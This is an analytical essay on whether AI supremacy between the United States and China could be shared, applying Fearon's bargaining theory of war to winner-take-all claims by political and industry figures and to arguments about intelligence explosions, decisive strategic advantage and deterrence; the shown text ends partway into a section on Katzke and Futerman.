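# Winner-take-all claims about AI, and whether they make supremacy impossible to share

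## What makes a stake impossible to share

A winner-take-all claim about artificial intelligence is the claim that one actor, usually a state, will lead in AI and that this leader will gain control over all others. Presidents, executives and essayists have made such claims since 2017, most often about the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes one of the bluntest, President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The prize is AI supremacy, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals.

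If the winner-take-all claims are right, Washington and Beijing have little to negotiate about, because supremacy can't be divided. Scholars of international relations call a stake indivisible when at least one rival will not accept a part of it, so no split satisfies both. The textbook example is a throne, which only one prince can have. There are three positions on whether AI supremacy is indivisible. The first is that it is impossible to share in fact. The second is that it has become impossible to share because of the way rivals talk about it. The third is that it could be shared in principle, and the obstacle is each side's distrust of what the other would do later. All three rely on the same theory of bargaining, and applying it requires defining a few terms from the AI debate.

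Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers.

These definitions are loose. Rendall and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the most competent humans, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and describes the term as a constantly moving goalpost. If the definition keeps changing, there may be no agreement on who reached AGI first. The bar for decisive strategic advantage also varies, because it depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening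 to destroy it. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require superintelligence to undermine that power's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

### Why some split should beat a war

The bargaining theory is the work of James Fearon, an American political scientist. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle that wars happen even though both sides know beforehand that fighting is costly. Whatever settlement a war eventually produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it at the outset. Explaining a war between rational governments therefore requires explaining why they failed to find a deal that both preferred, as well as why each had reasons to fight. Fearon's main result is that, under fairly broad conditions, such a deal always exists. Many scholars had assumed that rational states could be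 deadlocked because there was no deal that both preferred to war.

Take two states, A and B, that both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes the whole prize. War costs each side 0.1, win or lose. Then:

- A expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting.
- B expects 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting.

A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each ends up 0.1 better off than if they had fought, because each avoids losing 0.1 in the war.

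The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

Now suppose nobody can divide the prize, so A's share must be 0 or 1. If A gets 0, it does worse than the 0.5 it expects from war, so A fights. If A gets 1, B gets nothing, which is less than the 0.3 it expects from war, so B fights. Both would still prefer a split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, but no available settlement falls in that range. The two governments therefore go to war even though they are rational, agree about the odds and dislike war.

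Even an all-or-nothing stake produces war only when the costs of fighting are low relative to the prize, which is why Fearon writes that "small costs for fighting and bad luck" could make such a war rational. If B's cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.5, B's expected value from fighting falls to −0.1, and B would rather hand over the entire prize than fight for it. Low costs are a big assumption when both states have nuclear weapons.

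The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders like a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it, though Fearon allows that Hitler may be an exception. Third, the prize can be finely divided. Dropping the third assumption gives the all-or-nothing case, but Fearon offers two other explanations for why bargaining can fail, and he thinks both are better.

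One obstacle is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B, which knows something about its own forces that A doesn't, puts B's chance at 0.7. A holds out for more than 0.5 and B for more than 0.6. Together they demand more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both. B can't resolve this by explaining, because every state wants its rival to think it strong, so A has no reason to believe what B says. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had far better intelligence than Russia about the balance of forces in Northeast Asia, and Russian leaders refused to compromise partly because they thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan could not correct them without sounding like a bluffer or giving away its plans. The problem carries over easily to AI, which, as Rendall and colleagues note, is much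 harder to count than planes or missiles.

The other reason is a commitment problem: a deal both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

### Fearon's doubts about indivisible stakes

Fearon lists indivisibility third and grants that it is logically sound, but then more or less drops it. By his conclusion he is left with essentially the other two mechanisms.

He argues mainly that governments have several ways of dividing what looks indivisible. They can pay for it. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. They can link it to another dispute, so that each side gives way on one. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons apparently drew lots to allocate construction contracts among families without bloodshed.

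Even if the prize in the example can't be divided, A and B have three options that are better for both than war. A can take the whole prize and pay B something worth 0.4, which leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.4. A can hold the prize for six years in every ten, with about the same result. Or they can hold a lottery in which A has a 60 per cent chance, which is the same gamble as the war without the damage. The weakness of the lottery is that the loser, now holding nothing, may decide to fight after all. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

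Textbooks have largely followed Fearon on this point. *Issue Indivisibility*, on the teaching site Game Theory 101, treats indivisible issues as a cause of war in theory but not in practice, because states can make side payments.

Fearon concedes that for states in the middle of a dispute, creating an in-between settlement "often seems difficult or impossible". The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody proposed that the candidates alternate year by year. This was physically possible, but it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home. Likewise, rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries swapped provinces quite freely, but their successors could not, partly because nationalism had made giving up land more politically damaging at home.

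Fearon accepts that the issues that lead to war may often be indivisible in effect, but he blames "domestic political and other mechanisms" rather than the issues themselves. He usually points to domestic politics, but later in the article he describes another mechanism, which involves strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin, in large part because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. A dispute like this can seem to be about something indivisible when the real obstacle is that one side can't trust the other with a partial concession.

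Fearon's algebra is solid, but his claim that issues are rarely indivisible by nature has weaker support. He offers a handful of historical examples and an appeal to plausibility, without surveying disputes to count how often it holds. He also doesn't explain how domestic politics turns a divisible issue into an indivisible one. Stacie Goddard and Ron Hassner later tried to fill that gap with theories about how rivals talk about and understand what they are disputing.

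### Enormous, exclusive, indivisible

Much of the talk about AI conflates three claims: that the prize is enormous, that only one actor can hold it, and that it cannot be divided, even by agreement. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the period of monopoly that AGI would bring as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser", and concludes that each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before its rival does. That phrase includes the first two claims, but the conclusion also needs something like the third, which the phrase does not include.

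In Fearon's model, a bigger prize makes peace harder because the costs of war count relative to the prize. If the prize grows tenfold and the cost of war stays the same, each side's cost falls from 0.1 of the prize to 0.01, and the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. A small mistake about the odds can then close the range. If B puts its chance of winning at 0.43 when it is really 0.40, the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than 1. But such a mistake is a different obstacle from indivisibility and has different remedies. As long as the sides agree on the odds, the range never closes, however large the prize gets.

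A very large prize may also be easier to share. Most people would rather have half of an astronomically large fortune for certain than toss a coin for all of it, because the second half adds much less to their lives than the first. Suppose A and B feel this way and value any share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to them as the whole. Suppose, too, that war costs nothing. A still prefers any certain share above 0.36 to its 60 per cent chance of everything, and B prefers a deal to its 40 per cent chance as long as A gets less than 0.84. That range is wider than the one in the original example, where war was costly. Leaders may not value power the way people value money, and someone who thinks a share of supremacy is worthless will reject the square root. But that is a claim about what leaders want, and the size of the prize doesn't establish it.

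Exclusivity comes closer to making a stake impossible to share. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and Rendall and colleagues say that at most one party could win a race to AGI or superintelligence. If these claims are right, and being supreme means being ahead of everyone else, two rivals can't share the position. But they may still be able to share what it brings, or share control over whoever holds it, as a company's shareholders share its profits and control over its one chief executive.

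People have proposed arrangements in which states would share an exclusive prize. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws on the international organisation that states founded to build and jointly own a single global satellite communications system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies the idea directly, proposing an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI and safeguards against the leading country sliding into dictatorship. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a looser bargain, in which other states accept non-proliferation in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits.

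None of this shows that such a deal would work. Satellites never gave one of Intelsat's owners the means to disarm the others, and a country that hosts the world's only AGI project might be tempted to keep it. Once A has a decisive strategic advantage, it is almost certain to win a war and would lose very little by fighting, so the range shrinks to almost nothing and B can expect only a tiny share. The two sides therefore have to agree on any generous split beforehand, while the outcome is uncertain, and the agreement has to hold afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches such a deal, in which the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. The sketch relies on AI tools for self-commitment and on outside enforcers to make the agreement stick. If those fail,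 so does the deal, but the cause would be a broken promise rather than an indivisible prize.

Someone who claims that AI supremacy can't be shared has to show that no payment, vote, guarantee or share of the proceeds would be worth more to the side that is behind than its chances in a fight, even if the leader could be relied on to deliver it. Showing that the prize is large and that only one side can win it is not enough.

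## Claims that the leader in AI will rule the world, 2017 to 2026

The people who have called AI a winner-take-all contest were addressing schoolchildren, voters, investors or Congress. Most wanted to win an argument in their own country, and few were talking about bargaining. Readers usually see a single sentence out of context, and in several cases the next sentence changes its meaning.

### Putin's school lesson

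On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin spoke by video link from the Yaroslavl region to schools across the country. The event was mostly about choosing a career. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told the students that some countries had far more people than Russia and better technology, and that Russia would need new advances to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

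AI came up later in the session. *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, a report by the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, gives the line in English as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." RT reported an audience of more than a million people in 16,000 schools.

Putin went on to say that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the Associated Press (2017) translation. He also promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the entire world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today".

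Putin's promise to share AI was a weak one. Russia sells civilian reactors abroad but keeps its warheads, and a leader could share AI on those terms and still rule the world. Russia was also far from leading in AI in 2017, so the promise committed it to little. Still, Putin was describing a danger as well as a prize, and he did not say that Russia would refuse to share.

RT and the newspapers that carried the Associated Press story put Putin's line about ruling the world in the headline and the rest of his remarks further down. On 4 September, Meyer (2017) did the same in Fortune, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, but he corrected "more excitable outlets" that had reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Meyer thought Putin's worry about monopoly was close to that of Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared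 that a sudden jump to superintelligence would leave every competing project behind.

Other outlets dropped the qualifications. Political Wire (2017), an American politics site, quoted the ruler line and the preceding remarks on AI's opportunities and threats, but not those on monopoly and sharing. It followed them with Musk's reply that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. WIRED opened a story on a global AI arms race by saying that Russian students had received "tips on planetary domination", and CSUN's university blog reproduced the passage in *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017). By May 2018 the ruler line had reached the scholarly literature. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, begins with it.

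TechRadar, a technology news site, has since run Putin's line as a quote of the day and linked it to national security and the balance of power. That is a fair reading, since Putin also told the students that drones would decide future wars. A writer on a London School of Economics blog suggested that Putin may have meant new leaders in business and society rather than dominant nations. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about drones and his worry about a monopolist.

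In November 2023, Putin again told a conference in Moscow that the West had a dangerous monopoly over AI, adding that its chatbots were biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture, and that Russia needed its own (AFP, *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI*, 2023). Another country already led in AI by then, but Putin called for a rival product, which presumably means he did not think the race was over.

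### American essayists, executives and commissioners

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Most of the essay attacks people who want to regulate AI because they fear it. Near the end, Andreessen describes a risk he does believe in, writing, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to spread that use worldwide. He borrows his strategy from Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose."

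A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had fired, made a much longer case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays dated June 2024. He called AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence soon after. After his firing he founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

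In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over states without it. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, and possibly a lead of months, because automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he doesn't think the leader would need anything godlike to win. He warns that if America and its allies lose this race, "we risk it all".

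Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", at least in the early period around superintelligence, because either side could gain an overwhelming edge by secretly breaking it. But once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. He expects them to accept because they will know they can't win.

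The Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) condensed the series into a numbered list for a general audience. According to the list, American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and superintelligence would be the United States' most important national defence project.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a national AGI project. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

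The commissioners' explanations were milder than their analogy to the Manhattan Project. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover, and brought up the space race and the Apollo programme. The United States won that race without gaining control over the Soviet Union. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is an ordinary claim about history, and much weaker than the claim that one state will rule the rest. Even the Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years.

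Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most heavily qualified of the American statements. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mainly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. He hopes that the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to take the same bargain than to fight a superior foe.

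Amodei returned to the subject of China in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. The essay argues that the outcome depends on whether China can get millions of chips. If it can, the United States and China will both have powerful AI and the world will be bipolar. If it can't, the United States and its allies alone will have that technology, at least for a while. Amodei says it is unclear whether this would last, but he thinks a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage" because AI systems can help to build better ones. Both essays advocate policies, and export controls on chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'* reports that by September 2026 he was leading a call for the industry to "pace the frontier", and that Musk and OpenAI's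 Sam Altman had joined him.

### Trump in 2026

President Trump's statements are shorter, and he has made many more. In April 2026 he told Newsmax (2026) that China wanted AI badly "but they won't be able to as long as we're smart". He was talking mostly about jobs, new factories and cures for diseases, so the prize he had in mind was at least partly economic.

By September the argument had moved to safety. Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express reports that Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" and said that people attacking AI were playing into the hands of others who didn't want it to happen, possibly including China. The slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins" comes from the same weeks. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026), a piece for the conservative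 site Townhall, uses it in the headline. There it was an answer to Americans who wanted to slow AI down, and only indirectly a message to Beijing.

At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The name can mislead. Lautier explains in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, written for a French technology site, that Trump uses it for AI in general because, he says, there is nothing artificial about it. When Trump says that the United States leads in superintelligence, he isn't claiming that anyone has built the kind of machine Aschenbrenner describes.

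Two days later President Xi Jinping, Trump's main rival, was in Washington. That day Trump posted that Super Intelligence would be a big topic of their meeting, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). He may have meant that he would not trade away the American lead, or only that he didn't want new rules.

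Trump's longest recent comments come from a CBS interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, broadcast on 8 November. They spoke at the White House on the Friday after the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Douthat asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump answered that the risks were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was willing to work on them with Democrats, but he did not want regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position", as *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports. He said that if America didn't have the technology, China would, and that would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage".

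Trump also repeated the slogan, and said that the race was only between the United States and China. *Com derrota no Congresso, Trump aposta em diplomacia* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense, reports that Trump said he had told Xi that whoever wins this race wins overall, and that Xi was totally committed to AI. He called the meeting great. This is the only winner-take-all claim here that the speaker says he made to the rival in person, and he made it during friendly talks.

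### How Chinese officials talk about it

China's government set its own goal of leading in AI about six weeks before Putin's remark. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which calls AI a new focus of international competition and sets three deadlines. China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030.

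The 2030 target also includes a phrase usually translated as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but "a major world centre" is a fair translation too. The Chinese word *zhuyao* can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to settle the matter. The usual translation suggests a single top position, but a country can be a major centre alongside others.

The plan's aims were not only commercial, since one section covers moving AI advances between civilian and military institutions. It also commits China to taking part in the global governance of AI and cooperating on international rules. It contains no prediction that the leading country will control the others. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. This language is competitive, but it does not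 imply permanent supremacy, because a country can win the initiative and later lose it.

Abroad, Chinese officials talk mostly about governance. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms control conference, urging countries, especially the major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

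The competitive language continued. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call on the country to seize the commanding heights in industrial applications of AI. So Chinese officials mostly speak of leadership to ministries, provinces and companies at home, and of shared governance to foreign governments.

The governance language is hard to weigh as evidence. American export controls were already restricting China's supply of chips when Xi launched his initiative, and a country in that position has good reason to condemn monopolies, as Putin did. The documents show that Beijing's stated position is compatible with a settlement and that it has not publicly claimed that one country must end up ruling the rest, but they don't show what it would offer if it were ahead.

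### Sorting the claims

Only some of these statements are full winner-take-all claims, which involve both a single leader and control over everyone else. People often also take them to mean that the result would be permanent and that no deal is possible. The table separates these points.

| Who | One winner? | A permanent result? | Control over everyone else? | Rules out sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
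| Putin, 2017 | Yes | Doesn't say | Yes | No, promises to share know-how |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Yes | Doesn't say | Global dominance in AI | In effect, yes |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, probably a coalition | Possibly | Yes | Before one side has clearly won, but not after |
| US-China commission, 2024 | Only a first mover | Doesn't say | No | Doesn't say |
| Amodei, 2024–25 | Only if China lacks chips | Possibly | Military superiority | No, offers the benefits |
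| Trump, 2026 | Yes | Doesn't say | "Wins", without saying what | Not explicitly |
| Chinese officials, 2017–25 | No | No | No | No |

Only Putin and Aschenbrenner make the full claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, and both go on to describe something the winner would share. Only Aschenbrenner and Amodei discuss whether a lead would last, and both treat a permanent lead as a possibility. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind "could mean" being permanently left behind, and Amodei is openly unsure. Trump's slogan is nearly a tautology unless somebody says what the winner of AI wins. The phrase "a deep second position" suggests that second place exists and can be more or less bad.

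Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because he thinks the other side would cheat and would gain enormously by cheating. Fearon calls this kind of obstacle a commitment problem, and it doesn't imply that superintelligence can't be shared. If each government could be sure that the other would keep its word, Aschenbrenner's objection to an early treaty would mostly disappear.

Andreessen comes closest to ruling out a shared outcome, since "We win, they lose" allows no partial result. But it is a slogan near the end of an essay against regulation, and its history doesn't support a strict reading. The slogan comes from Reagan, who signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles on both sides.

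The offers to share are limited as well. Putin offers know-how, Amodei offers the benefits of the technology, and Aschenbrenner adds a promise of non-interference. None of them proposes giving the rival any control over the leader's AI, or any way to enforce the promises once the leader is far ahead. If the Chinese government took Aschenbrenner's predictions seriously, it would have to ask why a state with complete dominance would keep honouring a deal. He says little about that beyond hoping for a "solemn exercise" of American leadership.

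## The case that AI supremacy cannot be shared in fact

People who think AI supremacy cannot be shared in fact argue mainly from what a lead in AI would do, and the trouble with sharing follows from that. Two of the fullest versions come from Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and from Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. In outline, the argument is that AI starts to do AI research, which speeds up progress and turns a small lead into a large one. The leader uses that lead to build weapons that can disarm a nuclear power, and can then stop anyone who tries to catch up.

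### AI that does AI research

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI system improves equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, effort grows slowly, because it takes years to train a researcher. Once the system does most of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then becomes exponential if the difficulty stays about constant, but slows down if the difficulty rises faster than the effort.

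In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another part of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make AI about three times more efficient each year. By 2027, he thinks, the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company. He expects this to speed up progress about tenfold, rather than a millionfold. That would fit ten years of efficiency gains, about a factor of 100,000, into one year, which is roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

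Aschenbrenner concedes that the automated researchers would all need chips for their experiments, which he calls the most important bottleneck, but he argues that they would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. A friend, James Bradbury, gave him the best counterargument he had heard, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and contribute little to the leading models, presumably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them work on the wrong problems and don't know the companies' methods.

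His weakest calculation concerns whether good ideas run out. He reckons that algorithms improved a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, so new ideas can't be getting harder to find fast enough to stop the process. But the companies also bought far more chips in those years. If running more experiments produced some of the hundredfold gain, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than he predicts. His fallback is that such a huge one-off increase in effort would produce a large jump even if progress then petered out.

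The first step assumes that AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, and that thinking can largely make up for a shortage of chips. The first assumption looks less speculative than it did in 2024. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI companies.

### How a small lead widens

Aschenbrenner estimates that AI systems currently become more efficient by half an order of magnitude a year. At that pace, a country six months ahead of its rival has systems about 1.8 times as efficient. If both countries automated their research and progress rose to five orders of magnitude a year, the same six-month lead would make the leader's systems more than 300 times as efficient as its rival's. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

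Bostrom reaches a similar result by asking how long the jump to superintelligence takes. If it takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be making it at the same time, so the first to finish will probably have no competitor. If it takes decades, several projects will probably stay close to one another throughout. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

In the example, though, the lead in time is still six months. The follower is on the same curve, so in six months it will have everything the leader has now. Faster progress makes the leader much stronger than the follower for a while, but it doesn't by itself stop the follower from reaching the same capabilities. To keep its lead, the leader has to either use that time to stop its rival or pull further ahead each year.

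Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt the second route in *The Manhattan Trap*. If a leader pulled away gradually, its rivals would see a decisive advantage coming and could spy on the project or attack it long before then. The gains would also tend to spread across borders. They conclude that the argument for racing holds only if superintelligence arrives as a sudden leap, as nuclear weapons did.

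A lead also lasts only if rivals can't steal the technology behind it. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, and match the United States. The lead of months or years he describes therefore depends on secrecy that he thought the leading companies lacked.

### Weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent

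Aschenbrenner's main example for the military step in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition's technology, including guided munitions and better sensors, was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a military advantage of that size.

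Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example covers only part of the claim. For nuclear-armed opponents, Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. He also suggests that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons before launch, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the other side has.

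The standard for disarming a nuclear-armed rival is very high. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. If those had been nuclear warheads, three would have got through. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States would not go to war with China if it meant losing even one major city. Even if an attacker destroyed nine-tenths of 300 warheads on the ground and intercepted 99 per cent of the rest, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one got through. The leader's weapons would have to work nearly perfectly on first use, and its government would have to be sure of that in advance.

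According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They respond that people speculating about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason not to be confident in Fearon's answer, and it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's claim that it would "simply be no contest".

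### Why nobody could catch up

Aschenbrenner also expects the leader's economy to grow much faster, perhaps by 30 per cent a year or more. If two countries start out equal and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3, the first country's economy will be about ten times as large after ten years. He also thinks a dictator with superintelligence could rule indefinitely. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a robot army and police force would obey perfectly, and AI could check every citizen for dissent. In a footnote he describes a limited window before whoever is ahead "will have irreversibly pulled away".

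Growth alone wouldn't make the lead permanent, because a poorer country can still build a superintelligence once it knows how. The leader would have to forbid it and be willing to enforce the ban by sabotage or force. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a "singleton", and he asks whether a project that could create one would do so. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s and did not use it to rule the world. Bostrom thinks people hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI, such as aversion to risk and the difficulty of getting a large organisation to act together. Those reasons still apply if a human government is in charge, so predicting that its lead will be permanent means predicting its politics as well as the technology.

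### What half of a lead is worth

If all four steps hold, two governments could still agree that each will have an equally powerful system, but then there would be no supremacy to share.

Such a balance might still suit both, but Aschenbrenner doubts that it would last. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat who secretly built more would gain little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since a cheat who built a few could threaten everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on AI would resemble the world with no nuclear weapons.

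If the governments instead built one system and owned it together, its data centres would have to stand on somebody's territory, and whoever controlled the buildings and staff could lock the other owner out. Alternatively, one side could keep control and pay the other a share of what the system produces, but it could stop paying whenever it chose. Even if it were 90 per cent likely to keep paying in any given year, the payments would have less than an even chance of lasting seven years. A government concerned about its survival wouldn't give up much for payments that uncertain.

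People who hold this position think a half share is worth little because the technology would take away a usual protection against broken promises. Under an ordinary treaty, the victim of cheating can retaliate, which helps keep both sides honest. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the victim's means of retaliating.

### Win the race, or make sure nobody does

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies have to win, preferably by about two years. He wants a long lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months without losing its lead, to make sure it can control its systems, while one two months ahead can't. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, similarly calls for the "Free World" both to win the race to AGI and to avert the dangers that would remain after winning.

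Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner skips the hardest part. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and that Washington could then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

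In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also assume that sole possession of superintelligence would give a state overwhelming power, but they expect rivals to prevent it. They argue that no great power can safely let a rival get superintelligence, so states will sabotage any rival that gets close, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with physical attacks on its data centres. Because each side knows this, they expect neither to try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

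This could settle a dispute over an indivisible stake without dividing it, just as two princes can agree to leave the throne empty. The threat may not be credible, however. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

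### Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what happens to a country that races to build superintelligence.

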